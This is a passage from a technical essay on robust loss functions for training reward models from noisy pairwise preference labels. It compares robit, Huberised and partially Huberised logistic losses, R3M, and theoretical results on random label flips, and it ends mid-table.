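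*Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (Fu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2015) addresses this shortage by predicting each item's score from its features, which makes its model the closest of these to a reward model. Suppose 1,000 comparisons link 1,000 images. If each image has its own free score, the scores can match 999 of the comparisons exactly, leaving almost no inconsistency that could reveal a mistake. A linear model with 50 features can match only about 50 exactly, so about 950 dimensions of possible disagreement remain. This reasoning would apply to a reward model only if something prevented the network from fitting individual labels.

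Xu, Xiong and colleagues applied the method to real data with no planted errors, using the winning margins of 1,230 professional basketball games as graded comparisons between teams. Four of the thirteen most suspicious results were heavy losses by the Atlanta Hawks. Least squares ranked the team 18th, Huber-LASSO ranked it 17th, and deleting the suspicious games raised it to 15th. But all thirteen results were real, so whether to discount them depends on whether a ranking should reflect a team's usual form or its whole season.

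In another data set, seven people preferred one distorted image and four preferred the other, but after outliers were deleted, the image preferred by the four ranked higher. The researchers asked 20 more people under controlled conditions, and 80% agreed with the new ranking. They suggest that some viewers had looked mainly at the foreground, where one image was blurred, while others had noticed the blocky background of the other. The method identified the more common opinion, but the viewers who disagreed with it may have been careful too.

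Treating labels as numbers also penalizes the model when its score difference exceeds the highest possible label. If a worker gives the highest label, 3, and the model's score difference is 6, the residual is −3, although the model and the worker agree completely. The Huber loss limits how strongly this residual pulls the score difference down but does not remove the pull. Such penalties are more common when the only labels are 1 and −1, which is one reason to put corrections for label noise inside a logistic loss instead.

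### Shifted and random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the labels as ordered categories. Seven labels, from −3 to 3 with 0 for a tie, divide the line of possible score differences into seven intervals. Let s be the model's score difference, a and b the thresholds on either side of the recorded label, and L the logistic function. The probability of the label is

L(b − s) − L(a − s),

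and training minimises its negative logarithm while learning the thresholds from the data. For the top label, b is infinite, so a larger score difference always lowers the loss. The slope of the loss works out as 1 − L(a − s) − L(b − s), which always lies between −1 and 1. The pull of a badly wrong label therefore approaches a cap, as it does under the Huber loss, without anyone having to choose k.

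With symmetric thresholds, the method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of language model and data set. The researchers then corrupted between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways. "Shift" noise moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. "Random" noise replaced it with a uniform draw from the seven labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a second benchmark, for models based on Llama-3.1-8B:

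| Corrupted labels | RewardBench, shift | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shift | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |

Shifting every label made no clear difference. The RewardBench score was slightly higher than with clean labels when all labels were shifted, but 3.5 points lower when only 75% were, so changes of that size may be chance. The 3.9-point drop with 25% random labels may also be chance, and the RM-Bench results do not confirm it. Accuracy clearly fell on both benchmarks when 50% or more of the labels were random, and it was about the same as guessing when all of them were.

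Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the difference to random labels destroying the order of the categories, which shifts only blur. A shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse a preference. Three of the seven possible labels lie on the wrong side of any true preference, so replacing half the labels at random reverses about 21% of preferences.

Random labels also weaken the average signal. If the true label is 2, shifting half the copies down by one and half up by one gives an equal mix of 1s and 3s, with an average of 2 and a variance of 1. Replacing half the copies with random labels instead gives an average of 1 and a variance of 3, so estimating the average with the same relative precision takes twelve times as many labels.

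The researchers call the shifts "systematic" and compare them to workers who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But each shift is equally likely to go up or down, so the errors largely cancel, whereas a consistently biased worker's errors would not. The experiment therefore does not show that the method can handle such workers. It also does not show that ordered categories are more robust than the alternatives, because the researchers did not train models with the scaled or margin losses, or with regression, on the corrupted labels.

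## What each method becomes when the label is only A or B

When a label records only whether A or B is better, there is no residual to measure, because the difference in utility is not observed. A developer can still assume Student-t errors, but must apply them to the unobserved utilities. The developer can also cap a label's influence, after choosing which quantity to cap.

### Student-t errors in the hidden utilities

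The link function F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors in the hidden utilities. If that difference follows a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and unit scale, F is the cumulative t distribution, which gives the robit model. *Robit Regression* (Liu, 2002) presented this model as a simple robust alternative to logistic and probit regression. If instead each error follows a t distribution, their difference generally does not, although the difference between two Cauchy errors is again Cauchy.

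The loss for one comparison is −log F(m), where m is the margin. For the Cauchy distribution (ν = 1) this is −log(1/2 + arctan(m)/π), which takes one line of code. Differentiating gives the pull,

f(m)/F(m),

where f is the density. Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, use this ratio for any link function.

When the model strongly contradicts a label, m is very negative. The t density there is close to K/|m|^(ν+1) for some constant K. Integrating it from minus infinity up to m gives F(m) ≈ K/(ν|m|^ν), and dividing one by the other gives

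pull ≈ ν/|m|.

The table compares the links at unit scale:

| Link | Pull at m = −2 | Pull at m = −5 | Pull at m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 2.37 | 5.19 | 10.10 |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Robit, ν = 3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Robit, ν = 1 (Cauchy) | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Changing the scale of a link changes these numbers, but not whether the pull grows, levels off or falls. Under the probit link, the pull grows almost in proportion to the margin, as under squared error. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), is almost equal to −m when m is very negative, so its pull levels off at 1. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss therefore already has the linear tail of the Huber loss, and switching from squared error on ratings to Bradley–Terry training on comparisons also caps the pull.

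The robit loss is redescending, meaning that its gradient shrinks toward zero as the margin m becomes very negative. The gradient's magnitude peaks at 1.06 near m = −1.1 when ν = 3, and at 0.72 near m = −0.4 when ν = 1. The loss has the same drawbacks as the t loss on ratings: it is not convex, and early in training it may discount correct labels that the model has not yet learned to predict.

Even though logistic regression caps the pull, Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, found that its maximum likelihood estimate can be misleading when some responses are misclassified or some inputs are extreme. In a linear model, a comparison's effect on the coefficients is its pull times the difference between the two answers' inputs. The margin is proportional to that difference, so Hayashi and Eguchi study the pull multiplied by the margin. At m = −10, this product is about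 10 for the logistic link and still growing, whereas for the Cauchy link it is 0.99 and never exceeds 1 on the negative side. The robit model can therefore limit the damage from a wrong label on an unusual input, which the Huber loss could not do in regression.

The reweighting algorithm for t errors carries over too. Lewandowski, Liu and Vander Wiel (2010), in *Parameter Expansion and Efficient Inference*, treat both the hidden utility difference and its precision as missing data. Each round estimates them from the current fit and then runs a weighted least-squares regression. In terms of the margin, a comparison's expected precision is

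w = F_(ν+2)(m·√(1 + 2/ν)) / F_ν(m),

where the subscripts give the degrees of freedom. For the Cauchy link, w is 1 at a margin of zero, 0.14 at −2 and 0.026 at −5. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the algorithm can converge slowly and describe a faster variant. A neural network does not need either version, since gradient descent can minimise −log F(m) directly.

None of this helps when the conflicting labels all concern the same pair. If one label in ten is reversed, the best-fitting probability is 0.9 under every link, including the logistic. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the robit model as more robust to label-flipping noise than the logistic and probit models. That advantage depends on other comparisons of the same or similar answers that lead the model to predict a different label from the flipped one.

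### Stretched scores

Although every link can fit a preference of 90%, each needs a different score gap to do so. The gap is the value at which F reaches the required probability:

| Link | Gap for 75% | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% | Gap for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| Robit, ν = 7 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Robit, ν = 3 | 0.76 | 1.64 | 4.54 | 10.2 |
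| Robit, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 3.08 | 31.8 | 318 |

Large errors are common under a Cauchy distribution, so a preference is nearly certain only when the score gap is very large. A 99% preference requires a gap of 31.8, compared with 4.6 under the logistic link. Dividing all the Cauchy scores by a constant does not remove the difference. If both links are scaled so that a gap of 1 gives a 75% preference, a 99% preference requires a gap of 4.2 under the logistic link and 31.8 under the Cauchy link.

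The choice of link matters when a developer trains a policy on the scores. A common objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of producing one answer instead of another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. A heavy-tailed link therefore makes the policy favour answers with near-unanimous support much more strongly, relative to answers with moderate support, than the logistic link does. Best-of-N sampling is less sensitive to the link because it uses only the order of the scores.

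The stretching can also last longer in training. At a margin of +10, the scores already strongly favour the labelled response, and the logistic pull is only 0.00005. The Cauchy pull is 0.003, about 70 times as much, so easy, correctly labelled comparisons keep widening the gaps between scores.

The table also shows why the logistic link resembles a robit link with ν near 7. For both, the gap for a 99% preference is about 4.2 times the gap for a 75% preference. The curve of a t distribution with ν = 7 and a scale of 1.55 stays within about 0.1 percentage points of the logistic curve. Liu calls the approximation excellent. It breaks down only for very improbable labels. At m = −10, the rescaled robit pull is 0.61 and the logistic pull is 1.00.

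Bradley–Terry training already assumes tails about as heavy as those of a t distribution with ν = 7. Switching to a robit loss with ν = 7 would therefore make little difference except at extreme margins, and with ν = 30 the loss would be close to the probit loss, which is more sensitive to wrong labels. Gaining much robustness at ordinary margins requires a smaller ν, which causes more stretching.

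### How little comparisons reveal about ν

Residuals show how heavy the tails are when the labels are ratings, but when they are comparisons, the only evidence about ν is whether, for a given ν, one set of reward scores can account for the preference rates of different pairs.

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Every link can match these two rates with suitable reward gaps. The links differ only in their predictions for A against C, where the gap is the sum of the other two. C should win 0.5% of the time under the probit link, 1.2% under the logistic link, 2.3% under the robit link with ν = 3 and 5.1% under the Cauchy link. Distinguishing the probit link from the logistic link would take several hundred comparisons of A with C, even if the other rates were known exactly. Careless clicks also make C win more often, so a low estimate of ν may reflect flipped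 labels instead of heavy-tailed errors.

Most preference data do not allow even this test. In HelpSteer2, for example, each prompt has only two answers, and nobody compares answers to different prompts. If the two scores for each prompt can take any values, the model can reproduce the same probabilities under any link, so the likelihood is the same for every ν. A reward model restricts the scores because it computes them all with the same network, but a large network can usually adjust them to fit whichever ν the developer chose. Rankings of several answers to one prompt, like those collected for InstructGPT, contain more information.

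Even many repeated comparisons can leave ν uncertain. Ali and Aslam (2020), in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, fitted a robit model to 3,727 citations between four statistics journals, counting each citation as a vote for the cited journal. They tried six values of ν from 1 to 30. Three of the results, for fits with a uniform prior, are:

| ν | Score gap between top and bottom journals | Fitted preference for the top journal | p-value of the fit |
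|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 94.4% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 95.6% | 0.29 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 96.6% | 0.08 |

The observed preference was 94.2%. The gap triples between ν = 30 and ν = 1, while the fitted preference changes by only two percentage points and the ranking does not change. All six values of ν pass the test at the usual 5% level. Under a second prior, the fit with ν = 30 fails, with a p-value of 0.03, but the other five pass.

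Heavy tails are easier to interpret when the same item is judged several times. *Addressing Outliers in Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre, 2026) models how many days in a month patients took a medicine, adding a t-distributed term to each month's log-odds. If a patient who normally takes nearly every dose takes only 5 in 30 days, that month is visibly an outlier. With one trial per item, the count can only be 0 or 1, and averaging over the t-distributed term leaves a single probability, so the term only changes the link function. The same is true of preference labels when each pair of answers is compared only once.

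### Evidence from travel choices

Researchers who study how people choose between products or means of transport use the same hidden-utility model, usually with more than two options. *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors*, by Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021), compares probit and robit versions of this model. They first simulated 10,000 choices among four options, using t errors with ν = 2. The quadratic loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the true and fitted choice probabilities, was 70.1 for the probit model and 2.2 for the robit model. Across the 40,000 probabilities, this means typical errors of about 4.2 and 0.7 percentage points.

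That result shows what a wrong link can cost when the errors really do follow a t distribution. Their second test used real trips in London, for which people had walked, cycled, taken public transport or driven. The models learned from 9,658 trips by 4,000 people and then predicted one trip by each of 1,000 others:

| Model | Log-likelihood, training trips | Log-likelihood, test trips |
|---|---|---|
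| Probit | −8,295.6 | −962.0 |
| Robit | −8,099.7 | −955.6 |

One extra parameter raised the log-likelihood by 196 on the training trips but by only 6.4 on the test trips. The gain on the test trips corresponds to a rise in the geometric mean probability of the actual choice from 38.2% to 38.5%. The robit model still had an advantage when Krueger and colleagues allowed tastes to vary between travellers, so the taste differences they modelled do not fully explain the heavy tails.

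The estimate of ν was 2.23, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.7. This is far more precise than one could expect for a reward model, because this model had only 24 parameters to fit to thousands of choices. A more flexible version used a separate ν to compare each other mode of transport with driving. The estimate was 1.2 for cycling and 4.7 for walking, but for public transport it was 18.5, with an interval from 9 to 41. Even in this small model, ν is hard to estimate precisely once the tails are close to normal.

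The London coefficients are an example of stretching. From the probit model to the robit model, the coefficients for travel time roughly doubled and the coefficient for cost nearly doubled. Their ratio, which is the amount people would pay to save an hour, rose by only about 15%, and the intervals for the two models overlapped widely. An economist who needs only the ratio can therefore ignore the stretching, but it matters to a developer who uses the scores as rewards.

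The study is weaker evidence for heavy tails in reward models than it first appears. Krueger and colleagues compared the robit model with a probit model, in which a single observation's pull on the fit has no upper limit. They did not test a logistic model, the usual choice for preference labels, which already caps this pull. They also did not know which trips, if any, the survey had recorded wrongly.

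### Capping standardised residuals

The Huber loss caps residuals, so one way to adapt it is to define a residual for a label. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If we code that label as 1 and the opposite label as 0, the difference between outcome and prediction is 1 − p, and the standard deviation of the outcome is √(p(1 − p)). Their ratio is the Pearson residual. Under the Bradley–Terry model it simplifies to

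r = √((1 − p)/p) = exp(−m/2),

which is 2.7 at m = −2 and 12 at m = −5.

Cantoni and Ronchetti proposed the usual estimator in 2001, and *Robust model selection in generalized linear models* (2007) gives its equations. Each comparison contributes min(r, k)·√(p(1 − p)) times the difference in inputs, where r is the Pearson residual and k is the cap. Without the cap, this contribution is r·√(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p, which is the ordinary logistic pull. With k = 1.345, the cap applies when the margin m is below −0.59. The capped residual then stays at k while √(p(1 − p)) keeps shrinking as the label becomes less probable, so the pull falls towards zero like k·exp(−|m|/2), faster than under any robit link. The resulting loss is therefore redescending, unlike the loss from capping a rating's residual, where the pull stays constant beyond the cap.

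The cap also introduces a bias. Suppose the true preference for A is 90% and the model already has the right gap, 2.2. Each label for A pulls the gap up by 0.1. Without a cap, each label for B pulls it down by 0.9, but there are nine times as many labels for A, so the pulls balance. The cap reduces the pull of a label for B to 0.40, so the gap keeps growing until it reaches 3.8. Copas noted the same tendency in resistant methods for binary data generally. They give larger coefficients than maximum likelihood does, which suggests that the coefficients need shrinking.

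Cantoni and Ronchetti remove the bias by subtracting the average contribution that the model predicts, which is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.05 in the example. After the subtraction, a label for A pulls up by 0.05, a label for B pulls down by 0.45, and the pulls balance at a gap of 2.2 again. *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018) explains that the correction ensures Fisher consistency, meaning the method gives the right answer when the model is correct and the data are unlimited. The correction treats the 10% of labels for B as genuine preferences, so if they were all careless clicks, the gap of 2.2 would be too small.

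The cap limits the loss's gradient with respect to the margin, but not the size of the inputs. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) therefore combines this cap with weights that shrink as the inputs grow, as Mallows did for regression.

*Unified Robust Estimation* (2020) describes an approach that Pregibon proposed in 1982, which applies a Huber-type function to each observation's logistic loss rather than to its residual. For example, one can write the Huber loss as a function of half the squared residual, then replace that quantity with the logistic loss. Beyond the threshold, the resulting loss grows like the square root of the logistic loss. Since the logistic loss grows linearly, its square root grows ever more slowly, and the observation's pull on the fit again declines, though slowly.

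### The Huberised logistic loss

A more direct method is to cap the logistic pull itself. Let λ be a cap between 0 and 1. The pull, 1/(1 + exp(m)), exceeds λ when the margin is below

m₀ = log(1/λ − 1).

The Huberised logistic loss is the ordinary loss above this point and a straight line below it:

log(1 + exp(−m)) when m ≥ m₀, and −log(1 − λ) + λ(m₀ − m) when m < m₀.

The two pieces have the same height and slope at m₀. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studied this loss because it is connected to gradient clipping, a common way to stabilise neural-network training by limiting the size of each update. For a linear model, limiting the gradient from one example amounts to limiting its pull on the score. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) points out that outliers can still influence a fit clipped this way.

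The table compares the pulls of the adapted Huber methods, with k = 1.345 where it applies:

| Method | Pull at m = −2 | Pull at m = −5 | Pull at m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Huberised logistic loss, λ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Huber function of the logistic loss | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Capped Pearson residual, with correction | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

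Of these methods, only the Huberised logistic loss keeps a constant gradient with respect to the reward difference when the model contradicts the label. The ordinary logistic loss already limits the size of this gradient to 1, so a cap of 0.75 lowers the maximum by only a quarter.

The Huberised loss has no correction for bias, so it also widens the gaps between scores. If one label in ten disagrees with the rest, a cap of 0.5 raises the fitted gap from 2.2 to 2.8. The wider gap is an improvement if the minority labels are careless clicks on a clear-cut pair, but it exaggerates the preference if they reflect real disagreement.

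### R3M

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, arrived at this loss by another route. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own correction δ, so that the recorded label has probability 1/(1 + exp(−(m + δ))). The method assumes that most corrections are zero and penalises the rest. For each comparison it minimises

log(1 + exp(−(m + δ))) + λ|δ|.

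This is the logistic counterpart of Huber-LASSO, and minimizing over the corrections again removes them from the objective. A negative δ would increase both the logistic loss and the penalty, so the best δ is never negative. For positive δ, the slope of the objective with respect to δ is λ − 1/(1 + exp(m + δ)).

- If m ≥ m₀, the slope is positive for every positive δ. The best correction is zero, which leaves the ordinary logistic loss.
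- If m < m₀, the slope is zero when m + δ = m₀. The best correction is therefore m₀ − m. The first term becomes −log(1 − λ), and the penalty becomes λ(m₀ − m).

Together, these two pieces form the Huberised logistic loss. The R3M paper's update gives the same result. It sets δ to the larger of log(1/λ − 1) − m and zero, then updates the reward model with δ held fixed. Whenever δ is positive, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude λ in that step, so training with R3M follows the same gradients as training with the Huberised loss. R3M also produces a list of suspicious comparisons, those with positive δ, whose margins are below m₀.

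Bukharin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the learned rewards. If few labels are corrupt, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data. However, the theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over n comparisons but sums the penalty. This caps the pull of each comparison at 1. The logistic pull is always below 1, so every correction is zero, and the theorem describes ordinary Bradley–Terry training with bounded scores. The result is reassuring about the ordinary loss but gives no reason to prefer a lower cap.

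The case for a lower cap therefore depends on the experiments. The first set used three simulated robots and labels generated from their true rewards. There were three kinds of noise, each at three levels:

- "Stochastic" noise made mistakes more likely when two clips of behaviour were close in quality.
- "Myopic" noise gave more weight to the end of each clip.
- "Irrational" noise reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in quality.

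R3M produced a better robot policy than the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings. The table gives some of the average returns, as a share of what training on the true reward achieved:

| Robot and noise | Ordinary loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, stochastic, middle level | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Hopper, stochastic, middle level | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah, irrational, lowest level | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| HalfCheetah, irrational, highest level | 0.09 | 0.21 |
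| Ant, irrational, highest level | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The highest level of irrational noise reversed about a quarter of the labels, and neither method was effective against it. Some of the largest gains came under stochastic noise, which follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly except for the scale of the rewards. In that case, the ordinary loss already uses the correct likelihood and there are no outliers, so something other than resistance to wrong labels must explain those gains.

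One possible explanation is tuning. For each setting, Bukharin and colleagues chose the configuration whose policy earned the highest return. They tried nine values of λ for R3M in addition to the hyperparameters both methods shared, so R3M had nine times as many chances to produce a good result. Returns also varied a lot between the ten runs in each setting.

The chosen cap λ was 0.5 or less in 20 of the 27 settings, so every label that the model rated less than 50% likely had the same pull, however low the rating. In seven settings λ was 0.1, which puts m₀ at 2.2, so even labels that the model already rated 80% likely had that same pull. With this cap, a pair on which people split 60 to 40 would get a score gap of 2.6 instead of 0.4, as if 93% of them agreed. The scores still rank the two answers correctly, which may be enough to train a robot, but they no longer measure how strong the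 preference is.

The language experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A scaled log-ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities replaces the score. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on public comparisons of dialogues and summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained model's answers to 800 prompts against those of the starting model. The model trained with R3M won 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. R3M's advantage shrinks to 3.9 points on dialogue and 2.3 on summaries when losses are counted as well as wins. With 800 prompts, differences of this size could be partly chance.

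The researchers tried caps of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 here, which are much closer to the ordinary loss. R3M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude agreed with the human labels less often on these comparisons than on the rest, which suggests that more of these labels are mistakes, though the comparisons could also include more close calls or more cases where people's tastes differ from Claude's. R3M also beat ordinary DPO after the researchers reversed a random share of the labels, and its lead on summaries grew.

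## Whether a strongly contradicted label should keep its influence

When a reward model scores the answer labelled worse far above the other, either the label or the model is wrong. Such a label keeps its full influence on the fit under the ordinary and Huberised logistic losses, but its influence falls towards zero under the robit loss. A loss that never rises with the margin (the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other) is convex exactly when a label's influence never shrinks as the margin falls, so a redescending loss like the robit cannot be convex. Convex losses can fail badly when labels are flipped at random, but the losses that avoid this failure are slower to correct the model's own mistakes.

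### Four comparisons that defeat convex losses

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2010) gives the main result against convex losses. It covers every loss that is convex and smooth, never rises with the margin, slopes downwards at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. The logistic loss meets these conditions. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, Long and Servedio construct a tiny data set that some linear model classifies perfectly. After random flips, the linear model with the lowest loss gets half of the examples wrong.

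Long and Servedio were studying boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules, but the theorem also applies to a linear reward model. Such a model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, so the margin is the same weighted sum of the feature differences between the two answers. Flipping the label reverses the sign of every difference. In these terms, their construction consists of four comparisons:

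| Comparison | Difference in feature 1 | Difference in feature 2 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Puller" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 |
| "Penalizer" | 0.04 | −0.04 | 2 |

A model that uses only feature 1 ranks all four comparisons correctly. Suppose many people label each comparison and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss then gives weights of 2.75 for feature 1 and 4.50 for feature 2. The margins are 2.75 for the large-margin comparison, 1.01 for the puller and −0.07 for each of the two penalizers, so the model ranks half of the comparisons incorrectly.

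The two responses in each penalizer differ so little in feature 1 that a margin of 2.2, which fits a 90% preference, would need a weight of about 55. The large-margin comparison would also have a margin of about 55, and each of its flipped labels would add about 55 to the loss. The fit avoids these large losses by keeping the weight on feature 1 small. It then uses feature 2 to fit the puller, and this pushes the penalizers' margins below zero. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains the theorem similarly, by the large losses on flipped examples far from the boundary.

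Long and Servedio choose the size of the small differences to suit the loss and the flip rate. For the logistic loss with 10% flips, the construction works with any value below about 0.057 in place of 0.04, provided the other small differences change in proportion.

Long and Servedio also prove versions of the theorem for training that stops early or puts a fixed limit on the total size of the weights. In an experiment with 21 two-valued features and 10% of the labels flipped, three boosting methods had average error rates of 33%, 30% and 27% on their training data, although a majority vote of the features would have classified every example correctly before the flips. The method with 27% error used a loss that is a straight line for all negative margins, which caps the pull of a contradicted label. The cap helped somewhat in this case but did not solve the problem.

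### Why a lower cap is not enough

Menon and colleagues observed that the Huberised logistic loss is still convex and meets Long and Servedio's other conditions. The theorem therefore applies to it, whatever the cap. The four comparisons show how little a lower cap can change. The table gives the margins after 10% flips, with the Cauchy robit fit for contrast:

| Loss | Large margin | Puller | Penalizers |
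|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 2.75 | 1.01 | −0.07 |
| Huberised, λ = 0.75 | 3.20 | 1.02 | −0.05 |
| Huberised, λ = 0.5 | 4.34 | 1.19 | −0.03 |
| Robit, ν = 1 | 56 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Lowering the cap reduces the loss from flipped labels on the large-margin comparison, so the weight on feature 1 rises, but not enough to rank the penalizers correctly. The robit fit ranks them correctly because its loss grows only logarithmically with the margin.

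Menon and colleagues propose a different cap. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The logistic loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p, which has no limit as p approaches zero. The *partially* Huberised loss caps the size of this slope at τ:

−log p when p > 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τp when p ≤ 1/τ.

The second piece is linear in p rather than in the margin. Since p cannot fall below zero, the loss cannot exceed 1 + log τ, which is 1.69 for τ = 2. There, the gradient with respect to the margin has size τp(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model's probability for the label, p, approaches zero.

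To see why an upper limit on the loss helps, write ℓ(m) for the loss at margin m. If a share ε of labels are flipped at random, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·[ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m)].

The first term on the right is a constant times the loss on clean labels, so flips can change which model is best only through the sum in square brackets. This sum grows without limit as the margin grows for the logistic loss, but always lies between 1.39 and 1.69 for the partially Huberised loss with τ = 2. With 10% flips, the model that is best on clean labels therefore comes within 0.031 of the lowest possible average loss on noisy labels. Menon and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any τ.

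Their bound concerns the loss and does not guarantee accuracy, but a direct calculation for the four comparisons gives a stronger result. When ε is below 1/(1 + τ), the expected loss falls steadily as the margin rises. If some linear model ranks every comparison correctly, scaling up its weights indefinitely brings the total loss toward its lowest possible value, which no model that misranks a comparison can approach. With τ = 2, the construction therefore fails against this loss at any flip rate below one third, however small the differences are.

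The disadvantage is that the scores no longer measure the strength of a preference. Menon and colleagues note that the loss can represent only probabilities between 1/(1 + τ) and τ/(1 + τ). When τ = 2, that range is one third to two thirds, so a pair on which 70% of people agree gets the same unlimited score gap as a unanimous one. When τ = 10, this happens only above 91% agreement.

### The replication

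To test the theory, Menon and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a slightly blurred version of the construction, flipped 45% of the labels and trained a linear classifier. Over 500 repetitions, the logistic and Huberised losses did badly, while the partially Huberised loss often separated the classes almost perfectly. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the work with new code. They could not match the 45% results exactly, but with 20% of labels flipped, the partially Huberised loss was right every time and the other two did no better than chance.

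They also found that the original paper had misreported its settings. The Huberised cap was about 0.26, not 1, and τ was about 1.36, not 2. A cap of 1 would have left the logistic loss unchanged. With τ = 1.36, the calculation above guarantees success only for flip rates below 42%, which includes 20% but not 45%.

Both teams also tested the losses on data with a single feature, using 10,000 ordinary points and 50 mislabelled points about 200 times as far out. Under the logistic and Huberised losses, the 50 points moved the best weight to zero, which is the same leverage problem that occurs in regression. They had almost no effect under the partially Huberised loss.

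The results for neural networks are more mixed. Mizrahi and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The partially Huberised loss reached 87.8% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary loss. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the original paper had reported that the partially Huberised loss did better at the same noise level, but in the replication the ordinary loss did just as well, with 98.6% accuracy against 98.5% for the partially Huberised loss.

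### A convex loss that resists flips

Random flips do not change which model is best if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) show that the only convex loss with this property, up to scaling and added constants, is the straight line ℓ(m) = 1 − m, which they call the unhinged loss. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it keeps decreasing past zero as the margin grows. The gain from a correct label with a large margin then offsets the loss from its flipped copies.

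The loss has no minimum unless something limits the size of the weights. With such a limit, the fitted weights are proportional to the average feature difference, because every label has the same influence whether or not the model agrees with it.

Using the average feature difference as the model's weights can rank answers poorly even when every label is correct. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows this with another small example. Take one comparison with feature differences (1, 0), one with (0.05, 0.999) and two with (0.05, −0.1). Feature 1 alone ranks all four correctly. But the average difference is (0.29, 0.20), and a model with these weights gives the last two comparisons a margin of −0.006. The unhinged loss is robust in that label flips do not make it any worse, but it gets half of these comparisons wrong with or without them. Long and Servedio add that it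 has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

The same trade-off affects regularisation. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty on squared weights makes other smooth convex losses behave like the unhinged loss, because it keeps all the margins close to zero, where those losses are nearly linear. The penalty makes training more resistant to flipped labels, but it also removes the extra influence of contradicted labels, which a model needs to correct its mistakes.

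### The robit loss has no upper limit

Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover the robit loss because the loss is not convex, nor does the argument for the partially Huberised loss, because the robit loss has no upper limit. The Cauchy loss is 3.5 at a margin of −10 and 8.1 at −1,000. At the same margins, the logistic loss is 10 and 1,000, while the partially Huberised loss with τ = 2 stays below 1.7.

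This slow growth still makes the Cauchy fit fail in an extreme version of the construction. If 0.04 becomes 0.00001 and the other small differences shrink in proportion, ranking the penalizers well requires a weight on feature 1 of more than 200,000. Each flipped label on the large-margin comparison then adds about 13 to the loss, and the weights with the lowest total loss again misrank the penalizers. The logistic loss fails once the small difference is below about 0.057, and the Cauchy loss only once it is below about 0.000013. The robit model therefore tolerates much smaller differences, but its vanishing pull does not make it immune to flipped labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues make the same point about non-convex losses in general, and present evidence that some are not robust to flips when used with linear models.

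The table summarises what the theorems imply for linear models:

| Loss | Convex | Pull of a strongly contradicted label | Upper limit on the loss | Result under random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | Approaches 1 | None | Can fall to guessing |
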